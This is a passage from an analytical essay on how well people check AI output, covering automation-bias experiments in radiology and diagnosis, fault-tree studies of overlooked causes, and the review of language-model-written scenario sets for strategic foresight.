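The researchers offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this made no clear difference. The chance of winning it was worth only 7.5 pence to an average participant, on top of a £1.95 payment, so a larger reward might have worked. But someone who doesn't know the difference between two accounting methods can't learn it in the middle of a task just because the pay is higher.

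It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes, but they showed their participants the true results. Here nobody pointed out the errors. Someone who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to trust the machine less, so a careless reviewer could continue to check too little.

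People also spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones, an average of 54 seconds compared with 55. A supervisor who timed each check would learn little about whether the reviewer had found a problem.

### Doctors who followed wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked. Each X-ray came with a rating supposedly produced by an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

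The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those with moderate experience fell from about 81% to 25%, and the most experienced from about 82% to 46%. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got most of those X-rays wrong.

Those figures compare accuracy with good advice to accuracy with bad advice, so the damage done by bad advice is only part of the difference. If the least experienced radiologists would have been right 50% of the time alone, good suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and bad ones lowered it by 30. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, they would be right 62% of the time overall, which is better than working alone despite a severe automation bias. If they would have been right 70% of the time alone, the same suggestions would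 have lowered their overall accuracy.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 physicians trained in AI literacy into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from a language model, but the researchers had put errors into the recommendations that one group saw for three of the cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without these errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 23 points.

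van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a randomised trial of this kind as a clear demonstration of automation bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, is more careful. Sánchez accepts that wrong advice misled trained physicians and mammogram readers, but notes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and can't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

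In real clinics the errors come from the AI itself. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used an AI that had done well in the laboratory but did badly on hospital X-rays. It was right about 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands, the same score it would have got by answering "nothing wrong" every time, since 12 showed no injury or disease. Three of these examinations were shown to each of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take and often interpret such images. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw a heat map of the areas the AI had used, and later saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence.

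The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. It also did not help students with the examinations that showed a problem, where a missed diagnosis does the most harm. All participants trusted the AI less at the end than at the start.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The largest of these medical experiments suggests the opposite. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of the chance of disease. The researchers used the AI's real output, with no planted errors, and judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

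The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved their accuracy by about 4%.

To find out why the AI's estimates did not help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how the radiologists changed their minds. It uses odds, which are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

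log(final odds) = b·log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d·log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient did not. A perfect reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own reading (d = 1), but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. In the model that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own reading.

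Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's estimate is four times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent, and it is based on information she has not seen. She should move to odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. With the weights from the study, she would move only to about 30%.

The same formula also explains how an AI can make a radiologist's estimate worse even when she underrates it. If the AI's estimate rests entirely on a shadow in the lung that she has already taken into account, it adds no new information, and she should stay near 20%. The data suggest that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as if it were independent of their own, so she still moves to about 30%.

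The AI's advice helped when it gave a very low probability of disease, but did harm when the probability was intermediate. Radiologists who were unsure benefited, while those already confident that a disease was absent became less accurate. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy did not change. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

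Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output and had to answer questions about it correctly. In a survey afterwards, only 16% called the AI inaccurate. A chance to earn $120 for accuracy did not change the results, much as the far smaller bonus had made no difference with the emissions figures.

### How both results can be true

In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people followed too little of the correct advice and still followed some of the wrong advice. A doctor who can't judge the advice will do the same. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, she adopts the AI's answer 30% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

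She is right and the AI is wrong in 10.5% of all cases, and she gives up her correct answer in about 3% of all cases. The AI is right and she is wrong in 25.5% of all cases, and she keeps her mistake in about 18% of all cases. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 74.5%, but it would be 85% if she always accepted the AI's answer. An experimenter who planted wrong answers would see the 3% and report automation bias, while one who measured the average use of good advice would see the 18% and report that she neglects the AI.

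A trial that Sánchez describes shows the same pattern. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Some researchers found that people defer to machine advice and others found that people neglect it, but both may have been observing people who could not tell good advice from bad.

The form of the advice probably matters too. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw a single category, which they could only accept or replace. Those in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw a probability and answered with one, so they could move a little way towards the AI's answer. A radiologist who moved from 20% to 30% would have deferred slightly to the AI, but her answer would not have changed if she had been choosing between "disease" and "no disease".

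The findings on experience also seem to conflict. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best. In the chest X-ray experiment, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained from the AI, according to a later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Both results could hold if experienced doctors stick to their own view more often in general. They would then reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, and their net gain could be the same as a novice's. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work in which doctors with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

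Experienced doctors may also lose skill once they use AI routinely. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. If AI use was the cause, it may also weaken the skills that hospitals rely on when they expect senior staff to catch the AI's errors.

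### From known answers to forecasts

Some of these results apply quite directly to forecasts. A language model's forecast contains dates, prices and quotations, and checking them is much like checking emissions figures. The grain importer's analyst might well catch four in five mistyped numbers if she has the source open beside the forecast, but she would probably do worse if she had to find the source first.

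The 31% for errors that break a rule is a better but still rough guide to how she would do with faulty reasoning. She knows ports, while most participants in that experiment knew nothing about emissions accounting. But they had the rules on the screen, and there is no rule for how much a strike vote should raise the chance of a closure.

The chest X-ray experiment comes closest to forecasting, because the radiologists worked with probabilities and no test could settle most of the diagnoses. Its lesson about shared evidence applies almost directly to the analyst. Suppose she estimates 30% after reading the strike notice, and the model gives 40% based on the same notice. The model's figure may reflect better reasoning about the notice, but it adds no new evidence. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will count the notice twice.

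A middling probability from a model is also easy to misread. If ports of this kind close for a week in 5% of years, a forecast of 30% looks like a strong warning, even though it still gives the port a 70% chance of staying open. How far she should move her own estimate depends on what information the model had that she didn't, and she can't learn that from the number alone.

Researchers find it harder to plant a wrong probability than a wrong digit. Suppose an experimenter changes a model's forecast from 10% to 40% to see whether the analyst objects. If the true chance is above 25%, the altered forecast is closer to the truth than the original, and an analyst who accepts it has made no mistake. A change large enough to be almost certainly an error, such as 10% to 95%, is also one the analyst is likely to notice. The most damaging forecasting errors, such as 10% where 30% was right, are too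 small for the experimenter to be sure that the altered forecast is wrong.

These experiments were also short, and the machine answers in them were often wrong. Each teacher judged one exercise, and the machine's mark for it was always wrong. More than half of the scored emissions figures were wrong, as were half of the recommendations for one group of physicians. The complacency that builds up in an analyst who reads a sound forecast every week for ten months has no time to develop in a session with ten tables.

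## Whether people notice what a list of possible failures leaves out

A reviewer has to notice that a scenario is missing from a list even though no line in it looks wrong, whereas a teacher checking a mark or a radiologist checking an X-ray rating has the wrong answer in front of her. The best-known evidence on how well people notice such omissions comes from the 1970s, when three psychologists in Oregon asked people why cars fail to start.

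### The car that won't start

A *fault tree* is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. The failure is at the top, the main branches are broad kinds of cause, and the smaller branches below them are particular faults. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of systems such as nuclear reactors, which are too new to have a long record of accidents. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that although these analyses look objective, someone has to decide which branches to draw.

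*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested what happens when some branches are missing. One group of students saw a tree with seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

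Two other groups saw *pruned* trees with only three named branches. One tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the other lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches. Every group's instructions included a warning that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

The first pruned tree left out the branches for starting-system failures, ignition failures and mischief, so students who saw it should have counted those failures under "all other problems". Students with the full tree had assigned 39.0% of delays to those three branches and 7.8% to "all other problems", so the figure for "all other problems" in the pruned tree should have been about 46.8%. According to Slovic and colleagues, it was only double the 7.8% from the full tree.

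The estimates had to add up to 100, and students gave most of the missing branches' share of delays to the branches they could see. The table below is calculated from the published figures. Its fourth column shows what the estimates would be if students forgot the missing branches completely and scaled up all the remaining branches in proportion.

| Branch | Full tree | Pruned tree, allowing fully for what is missing | Pruned tree, forgetting what is missing | Pruned tree, students' actual answers |
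|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53.2% | 53.2% | 87.2% | About 85% |
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 46.8% | 12.8% | About 15% |

The doubling therefore overstates how much the students noticed. In the full tree, "all other problems" got 7.8% and the branches that were later removed got 39%. Someone who forgot the removed branches would still raise "all other problems" to 12.8% (7.8/0.61), because the remaining shares have to add up to 100%. Someone who fully allowed for them would raise it to 46.8% (7.8 + 39). The students went less than a tenth of the way from 12.8% to 46.8%.

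A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This may matter more to an organisation than how people divide up the causes. A short list of threats can lead readers to overweight each listed threat while underestimating the total danger.

Suppose the grain importer's analyst would attribute 30% of future port closures to strikes, 25% to storms, 10% to floods, 25% to an attack on the customs computers and 10% to everything else. A language model then gives her a list of causes that omits the attack, so the attack's share should move to "everything else", raising it to 35%. If she forgets the attack as thoroughly as the students forgot the ignition system, she will instead attribute 40% of closures to strikes, about 47% to storms and floods together, and only about 13% to everything else. If the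 importer divides a $100,000 budget in the same proportions, it will spend about $13,000 instead of $35,000 on measures that help whatever the cause, such as storing spare grain inland.

### Mechanics did better, but not well

Students may know little about cars. Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive" to the missing branches as lay people.

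When a list of possible car failures left out branches such as the ignition system, mechanics raised their figure for "all other problems" by about half as much as they should have, and students by about a fifth as much. Some of the mechanics' increase would also have come from scaling up the remaining branches rather than from noticing the omissions. Half is a poor result for people who repair ignition systems for a living.

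In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, Ofir (2000) found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still did not allow fully for what was missing. A port specialist should therefore review an importer's list of possible failures better than a new recruit would, but would probably still not allow fully for what the list leaves out.

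Nobody in these comparisons checked the answers against repair records. The "correct" 46.8% came from other students who saw the full tree, and they may have given ignition too large a share because the diagram reminded them of it. The experiment therefore shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. Either way, a reviewer's estimates are supposed to be a check on the list, and they are a weak check if they change whenever the list does.

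### Three explanations for the small "other" category

The usual explanation is *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The word "ignition" makes people think of dead spark plugs, but "all other problems" brings few examples to mind. In research Slovic and colleagues summarise, people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, but diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers the researchers examined had printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The researchers caution that newspapers may reflect what people already find important as well as influence it.

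Students could also have had a sensible reason for their answers. The instructions described the named branches as the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting. A student who trusted whoever drew the diagram could reasonably conclude that anything left out was minor, and so give a small figure for "all other problems."

A third possibility is that some causes fit under more than one branch. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could go under either the battery branch or the starting branch. If the starting branch is missing, a student can properly count the cable as a battery problem, which should raise the battery's share.

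Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied the credibility of the cover story, separately observed which causes people came up with, and examined how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem where a tree's designers could not remove it. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in "all other problems".

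The result on credibility is slightly reassuring for people who review machine-generated lists, since it suggests that trusting the author more would not make the problem much worse. It also means that automation bias is a poor name for the error. People neglected the missing causes because they did not think of them, and telling them to be more sceptical of the author would probably not have helped. But the 1994 cover stories concerned ordinary fault trees, and they could not reproduce the trust a reader might place in a confident chatbot.

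### What happens when one branch becomes two

Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch into two that covered the same causes, and people gave the pair more importance than they had given the single branch. Splitting "strikes" into "strikes by dockworkers" and "strikes by lorry drivers" in a list of threats to the port could likewise make strikes seem a bigger danger, although the actual risk would be the same.

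Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed *support theory* to explain results like this. In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely.

An author can therefore influence a reviewer without writing anything false. If a list has detailed entries for strikes and a single line for "technical problems", she will tend to assign strikes a higher probability. Splitting threats into separate entries can also inflate very small probabilities. If the analyst is reluctant to write less than 2% beside any threat, ten far-fetched threats will total at least 20%.

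Adding scenarios to a list has a drawback. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. Their example is genetic engineering, where scientists publicly raised some remote risks of contamination and soon regretted it, as the public debate moved on to increasingly frightening scenarios. A reviewer who adds every threat she can think of will leave fewer gaps, but she may also draw attention and money away from the threats that matter.

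### Asking people to think of more causes

If people overlook missing causes because those causes don't come to mind, making them search for more causes before they give any numbers could help. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found that managers also assigned too little probability to the catch-all category, and that the bias shrank when they had to generate further causes themselves.

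This remedy can go wrong. In one of Ofir's four experiments, people asked for more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked for fewer. The first group found the task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes must be rare. Someone who has found nine threats missing from a list of threats to a port, but struggles to find a tenth, may likewise conclude that the list is nearly complete.

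Two further experiments showed that this depends on knowledge. People who knew little about the subject relied on how easy the search felt, while those who knew more relied on what they had recalled. This could explain why generating causes helped the managers, who presumably knew their own business. It also suggests giving the task to people who know the subject and asking anyone else for only a few additions.

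An organisation can also use the new causes an analyst finds without relying on how the search felt to her. If she adds "attack on the customs computers", she has filled a gap in the list, whatever percentage she later assigns to "everything else". Her additions are more useful to the importer than her opinion about whether the list is complete.

The importer could learn little from her confidence in that opinion. In a related experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, only 73% of their answers were correct. About 30% of participants gave odds above 50 to 1 for the false claim that murder was more common than suicide, possibly because murders are easier to recall. An analyst who approves a list because no other threat comes to mind may be just as confident.

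Past records offer another way to estimate the total danger. Slovic and colleagues note that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, yet engineers do not usually calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. Such a figure includes failures from causes that nobody had listed. The importer could similarly look up old port closures and count how many had causes missing from the model's list. If four in ten did, she would have grounds for putting roughly 40% beside "everything else", though the records cannot include a kind of attack that has never happened.

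### How far this applies to reviewing a list

The branches the psychologists removed (starting system, ignition system and mischief) accounted for 39% of the delays in the full tree, and a competent author would rarely forget so much. If the missing branches had accounted for only 3%, the correct answer for "all other problems" would have risen from 7.8% to 10.8%, while someone who forgot them would have answered about 8.0%. An experiment would need many participants to detect that difference. A threat missing from a real list may well be this unlikely and still do the most damage.

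People also wrote these lists, and the researchers chose what to leave out. Language models may leave out different things, which readers may find easier or harder to notice. Cars are also more familiar than most things organisations forecast. Almost every driver has heard of an ignition system, so the students were failing to think of something they already knew. But an analyst may never have heard of the system a port uses to clear cargo, in which case she couldn't recall it.

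The most important difference is that participants had to divide 100 delays among the branches, and nobody asked them what the diagram had left out. A mechanic asked directly might have named the ignition system within seconds. The experiments therefore show what people do when they use an incomplete list for another purpose. They do not measure how often people catch missing scenarios, whereas the emissions experiment did measure how often people caught wrong figures.

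Reviewers often assess the listed threats without looking for missing ones. An analyst who gets a form listing six threats, with a box for the probability of each, will probably spend her time filling in the boxes. A reviewer could assign 47% to "everything else" without being able to name a missing threat, or could name one immediately and still give it too low a probability. An organisation that wants both a complete list and sensible probabilities has to ask for them separately, and it should ask for the missing threats first, before reviewers have divided the full 100% among the listed ones.

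## Scenario sets written by language models

Foresight teams help organisations prepare for futures that nobody can forecast with confidence, usually by writing a handful of scenarios and asking what the organisation would do in each. The best-known example is the oil company Shell, whose leaders had worked through a scenario of disrupted oil supplies before the 1973 embargo began. Preparing a set of scenarios can take weeks of research and workshops. A language model can draft a set in minutes, so the team checks scenarios instead of writing them.

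### What foresight teams use the models for

In mid-2025, the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds of them used AI in some part of their work, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*. Most of those used it to gather and summarise material. Fewer used it to suggest ideas and challenge the team's own, and only a handful had built it into the whole process.

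It is less clear how many let AI write scenarios. UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* reports that, in the same survey, 69% used AI to analyse trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for early signs of change. These are probably shares of the people who use AI, so 63% would be about 42% of everyone surveyed. But the foreword to the survey report by the OECD and World Economic Forum (2025) mentions only "a smaller group" experimenting with AI as a partner in scenario design, so many of the 63% may use it for small parts of the job.

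Practitioners most often named saving time as a benefit (39%). Their main worry was whether they could rely on the output, and some found it shallow or derivative. The World Economic Forum warns that foresight practitioners can end up spending more time validating than imagining.

### Where the human check comes

The OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, published in December 2023, describes how two staff members used a chatbot to prepare for strategy meetings. Before using it, they wrote down what their organisation did, which partners and decision-makers it dealt with, and which outside forces, such as elections, might affect it. This took about half the time they had.

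They then used seven prompts. They gave the background in the first, and in the next three asked for the organisation's main objectives, changes among its partners that could disrupt those objectives, and surprising changes in the wider world. They used the fifth to request four contrasting stories built from those answers, and the last two to request strategic questions and a table comparing the stories.

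The user gives feedback after every answer, so they can correct a list of changes before the model builds four stories on it. To fill gaps in the list, the OECD staff advise adding items from one's own research, if there is any. But they used the model because they had no time for that research, and a reviewer equally short of time would have little to add. The staff also warn that without thorough review, the results would not meet the standards for official publications.

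*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop in Borås, Sweden, where people made the main choices before the language model wrote anything. The participants were ten managers of a municipal energy and environment company that was planning its future recycling system. They had a table of seven themes, such as sorting and energy supply, with two or three possible directions for each, and two groups each picked one direction per theme. A facilitator turned their choices into prompts for ChatGPT 3.5 while the managers listened to a presentation. The groups then discussed the draft scenarios and helped revise them.

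This procedure lets a reviewer check the text against the prompt. One group's prompt called for more reuse of products and for recycling "to the greatest extent possible". The published scenario mentions neither and instead describes reduced recycling efficiency. This does not strictly contradict the prompt, since a city could recycle everything it can and still do so inefficiently, but the model seems to have dropped two of the group's choices. Persson and colleagues do not say whether anyone noticed. Some managers did raise a different objection, that ChatGPT had presented trends they considered bad as good news.

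Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that helping to create a scenario had given them a sense of ownership, which makes people more likely to act on a scenario but could also make them slower to find fault with it. Half of them thought the scenario they had helped create captured the future best, which Persson and colleagues take as a sign that people were not biased towards their own work. But there were four scenarios to choose from, including two written beforehand, so people choosing at random would have picked their own only a quarter of the time. With six replies, at least three people would have picked their own by chance about 17% of the time, so the survey cannot show whether the managers were biased.

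George Shinkle and two colleagues tried out AI-written scenarios in seven runs of an executive MBA course and more than a dozen sessions with consultants, according to an article from UNSW Business School. They divide the work into prompting, testing and tuning. In testing, managers check whether the scenarios account for the main uncertainties, cover the range of possible futures and make sense for their organisation. Tuning then changes the time horizon, complexity or tone.

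Managers can check whether a story makes sense by reading it, but to check whether the set covers the range of possible futures, they have to think of ones it leaves out. Mechanics and students did badly at a similar task in the fault-tree experiments. UNSW Business School reports no measure of how often the managers succeeded.

### How a scenario set can be wrong

A scenario is not necessarily wrong if it is unlikely or never happens. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) takes five requirements from the literature on scenario planning. Each scenario should be possible, free of contradictions, relevant to the organisation's decisions and different from what the organisation already expects. The scenarios should also differ from one another in more than detail.

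An *internal contradiction* is a combination of events that can't occur together. Abdelwahed and colleagues give an example based on the 1973 oil crisis. Oil producers can keep up an embargo only while they act together, so a scenario in which their alliance splits but the embargo continues contradicts itself. A reader can miss the contradiction because each sentence is reasonable on its own and the conflicting events may be several pages apart.

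A *false premise* is a mistake about the present that a scenario depends on. For example, a scenario for the grain importer might describe the port as having one railway line when it has two. The OECD tells users to check for invented facts but also reminds them that scenarios are fictional and that unbelievable things happen. The reminder is sound advice about the future, but it makes it easy for a reviewer to excuse a mistake about the present. She needs to separate factual claims about the port today from imagined events there.

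*Near-duplicates* make a set look larger than it is. The importer might receive three stories in which a strike closes the port for ten days, with dockworkers striking in the first, crane drivers in the second and customs officers in the third. If it would store the same amount of grain inland in all three cases, the stories amount to one scenario.

A set can be free of these three faults and still have missing scenarios, which leave no trace in the text.

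### Measuring how much scenarios differ

The simplest way to measure how much scenarios differ is to count the *drivers*, the factors whose values distinguish one future from another, on which they differ. The Swedish managers' two scenarios had the same choice for four of the seven themes and different choices for the other three. Persson and colleagues found the two somewhat similar in style and meaning, and attributed this to the overlapping choices. The managers' table allowed 288 combinations, and the workshop discussed four scenarios.

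Polyscene, a planning program rather than a language model, searches such combinations automatically. An analyst specifies the actors, their goals, the possible events and the drivers that matter. The program then looks for believable sequences of events up to a set length, and keeps one for each combination of final driver values. In the oil example, the drivers are whether the producers act together and whether there is a war, which gives four possible endings. The program leaves out the ending that the organisation already expects.

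Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene on data from 1 January 2021, allowing up to five events per story. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, so there are 32,768 combinations. The program returned eight scenarios, with wars between five of the pairs. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each was the final event in one of the scenarios. A set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

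The starting data predate these events, but Abdelwahed and colleagues published the work in 2026 and could have known what had happened when they chose the countries and the list of possible events. The results therefore do not show that an analyst in 2021 would have covered as much.

Under their definition, two stories with the same ending also count as the same future. If the importer's only driver is whether the port is open, a strike and a cyberattack both end with "closed", and the program keeps only one. Yet the importer could prepare for a strike by talking to the union, which would not help against a cyberattack. The analyst can solve this by making the cause a driver, but only for causes she has thought of.

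Another approach measures how far apart scenarios are. *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) applied it to SSP1 to SSP5, five storylines that climate researchers use to describe how society might develop up to 2100. The table ranks the ten pairs of storylines from most to least alike by their calculated distance.

| Distance | Pairs of storylines |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | SSP2 and SSP4 |
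| 3.7 | SSP1 and SSP2; SSP3 and SSP4 |
| 3.9 | SSP1 and SSP4; SSP1 and SSP5; SSP2 and SSP3 |
| 4.6 | SSP2 and SSP5 |
| 4.8 | SSP4 and SSP5 |
| 5.5 | SSP3 and SSP5 |
| 5.6 | SSP1 and SSP3 |

Carlsen then asked ChatGPT 3.5 to compare the five texts. It correctly named SSP2 and SSP4 as similar and described SSP3 as distinct. It also grouped SSP1 with SSP5, saying both focused on sustainable development. Carlsen counts this grouping as fairly good because SSP1 is SSP5's nearest neighbour. But three other pairs are closer, and SSP5 is on average the furthest from the rest. SSP5 describes rapid growth powered by fossil fuels, so "sustainable development" is a poor summary of it. The comparison took less than 15 minutes and could help a reviewer find duplicates, though the reviewer would still have to read the texts.

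Neither method can show that a set of scenarios is complete. The average distance between storylines in Carlsen's table is about 4.2, and deleting SSP2 and SSP4 raises it to 5.0 because the three remaining storylines are far apart. An organisation that judged its scenarios by average distance could therefore raise its score by deleting some of them.

### What reviewers approved

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to write 8,356 short scenarios about what could go wrong when AI agents (programs that act with some independence) help with or take over office work. The prompts covered 2,078 tasks from an American database of occupations. Forty-five workers in ten kinds of job then rated scenarios about their own work from 1 to 5.

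The workers gave the scenarios average ratings of 4.03 for plausibility, 3.94 for connection to the task and 3.70 for usefulness, but only 2.96 for originality. A second language model rated all 8,356 scenarios and gave them 4.81 for plausibility and only 1.80 for originality. La Malfa and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that the scenarios are well grounded. However, a set meant to prepare people for surprises should include some scenarios they had not already thought of.

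The study says the workers evaluated 450 scenarios, but it drew ten for each kind of job and gave the same ten to everyone in that job. The 450 ratings therefore cover about 100 different scenarios, or 1.2% of the total. A random sample of 100 is enough for a fair estimate of average plausibility but much too small to find rare faults. None of the ten questions asked what was missing.

Approval was even higher in a study of hazard analysis, the search for ways a machine could cause harm. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and a list of hazards, then asked it for 50 *unsafe control actions*, such as braking too late, and 50 *loss scenarios*, which explain how a hazard could arise. People familiar with the method labelled 39 of the actions and 49 of the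 scenarios correct and useful.

The 98% for loss scenarios looks doubtful. The list of hazards came from a handbook and included examples from other systems, among them a satellite, a surveillance drone and a nuclear power plant. The model linked 22 of its 50 loss scenarios to hazards from these other systems, and the reviewers labelled all 22 as correct and useful. In one of them, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes.

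Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these labels by noting that the method allows a loss scenario to be linked to a hazard alone, without an unsafe control action. But the hazard should still belong to the system under study, and their own definition of an incorrect scenario includes one that is unrelated to the system or its environment. If all 22 were incorrect, the share of good scenarios would fall from 98% to 54%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because one of the borrowed hazards, getting too close to terrain, could apply to an aircraft.

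The foreign hazards worked much like planted errors, although nobody intended them as a test. The reviewers rejected none of the scenarios built on them. They may have judged whether each sentence was true in general rather than whether it belonged in this analysis. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may contain mistakes and that their case study is very small.

### Why approval says nothing about what is absent

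Suppose a model writes six scenarios for a port, and reviewers rate their plausibility at 4.5, 4.5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, an average of 4.0. The cyberattack scenario gets the 3 because nobody remembers one happening. If the model had left it out and the other ratings had stayed the same, the average would have been 4.2, so the set would have looked better despite missing a scenario.

Rating the scenarios on a list estimates what share of them are good. People using the list also need to know what share of the important scenarios it includes, and the two shares can differ widely. Raeisdanaei and colleagues note that a small system with 20 control actions can have 320 loss scenarios. If 49 of the 50 scenarios on a list are good, reviewers would report 98%. Those 49 would cover 82% of the important scenarios if there were 60 in total, but only 15% if there were 320.

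Reviewers need a second source to find what a set of scenarios leaves out. La Malfa and colleagues added 222 recorded incidents and 11 failures from a study of AI agents to the scenarios that the model had written. These real cases led them to create a category for geopolitical and security risks. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell into it, probably because each prompt started from a single job task. Even if the workers had given every scenario full marks, their ratings would not have revealed that this category was missing.

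Gaps are also easier to find when someone can list all the possibilities in advance. In another part of the hazard study, a model classified 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook by whether they belonged together. It identified that exposing a bystander to radiation could injure that bystander, a connection missing from the handbook. The check could reveal this omission because every pair needed a yes-or-no answer. Nobody can list every possible cause of a port closure to check in the same way.

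An analyst who lists threats before seeing the model's list can use the overlap to estimate roughly how many threats both missed. Suppose she lists 12, the model lists 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The model listed 8 of her 12, or two-thirds. If its 20 are also two-thirds of all the threats that matter, there are about 30. The two lists together contain 24, so about 6 are still missing. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, and if she and the model tend to miss the same threats, the true number is higher.

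None of these studies planted a contradiction in an AI-written scenario set, or removed an important scenario from one, to see whether reviewers would notice, so they don't show how often reviewers catch either fault. Raeisdanaei and colleagues suggest studying how engineers check AI-written hazards. The fault-tree experiments did remove branches, but from trees that people had drawn.

### The argument about synthetic foresight

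According to an argument from the study of nuclear strategy, a scenario set may do harm even if it has no obvious fault. The argument concerns *synthetic foresight*, which means futures that an AI system imagines for people making decisions in a crisis. Foresight explores what is possible, rather than estimating what is likely as forecasting does. The concern is that people will mistake this exploration for a prediction if software presents a vivid story with a percentage attached.

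This could make a crisis worse in three ways. Leaders who repeatedly see the same unlikely disaster simulated may come to treat it as a normal part of planning. They may read an ambiguous act, such as a military exercise, as hostile because the software labels it so. Their precautions may then alarm the other side, whose own software labels them as preparation for an attack, so each side's response seems to confirm the other's scenario.

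Some evidence supports the first step, that people treat scenarios as predictions. The Swedish survey asked the managers which scenario best captured the possible future. Shinkle and colleagues suggest scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on probability, effect on current business, urgency and disruption to strategy, then adding up the scores. A very unlikely scenario that scores 5 on everything else gets 16, which ranks it above a very likely one that scores 3 on everything else and gets 14. An organisation that wrote more extreme scenarios would find more of them near the top of its list.

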